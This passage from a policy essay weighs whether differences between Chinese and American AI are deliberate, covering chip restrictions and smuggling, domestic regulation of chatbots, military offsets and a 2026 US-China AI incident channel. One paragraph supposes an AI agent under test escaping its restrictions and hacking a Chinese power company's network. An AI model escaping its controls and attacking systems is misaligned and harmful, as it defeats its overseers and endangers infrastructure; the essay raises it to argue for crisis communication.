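According to the argument for divergence, a state will make its systems unlike its rival's because similarity is dangerous. Few of the differences between Chinese and American AI clearly began as attempts to avoid similarity. One way to tell whether a difference is deliberate is to ask whether the country would keep it if it no longer had to.

Chinese buyers have gone to great lengths to obtain American chips, which is some evidence that they used different hardware out of necessity rather than preference. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, some of them to China.

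In the summer of 2025, Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weaker chip, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They raised security concerns, but they also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. That December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The difference between the chips used in the two countries began with American restrictions, but it had become partly a Chinese choice. China made that choice mainly to avoid depending on a rival, and secondarily to make its systems harder to attack.

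Domestic politics explains most of the political requirements that China and the United States place on their own AI models. The Chinese Communist Party controlled newspapers and websites long before it regulated chatbots, and it would probably regulate them the same way if the United States had no AI industry. Trump's order grew out of an argument among Americans. Rivalry does affect how each government talks about the other's models.

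The clearest cases of a state choosing to differ from a rival in order to defeat it are military. Two examples are the Second Offset and China's plans to deceive and overload enemy AI. In each case, the state was weaker in some respect and avoided a contest it expected to lose. The United States had fewer tanks than the Soviet Union, and China has less experience of modern war than the United States. A state that takes a different approach is therefore usually responding to a specific disadvantage, and may go back to imitating its rival when that disadvantage is gone.

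A state can take a different approach from its rival simply to force the rival to respond. Mauro Gilli told Gady that the American B-1 bomber made the Soviet Union divert money from offensive weapons to very expensive air defences. Such an approach can be useful even if the rival eventually finds a way to counter it.

### Reasons to be understood

States that prepare to fight each other still have reasons to make some of their behaviour predictable. In theory, programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in situations where other programs could not. Governments cannot tell so easily what a rival will do, but they can talk. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

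The two governments went further after Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. American officials call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

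An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American company escapes its restrictions and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and might think the American government had ordered it. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and how to stop the agent. They would need to reveal where the agent came from and what it was doing, but not how the model works.

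But a government that had ordered the attack could give the same explanation. The other side would need some way to check it, such as records of the agent's activity, and those records could reveal secrets. Both governments may therefore want to agree in advance on what they would share.

A communication channel also works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US Defense Secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined.
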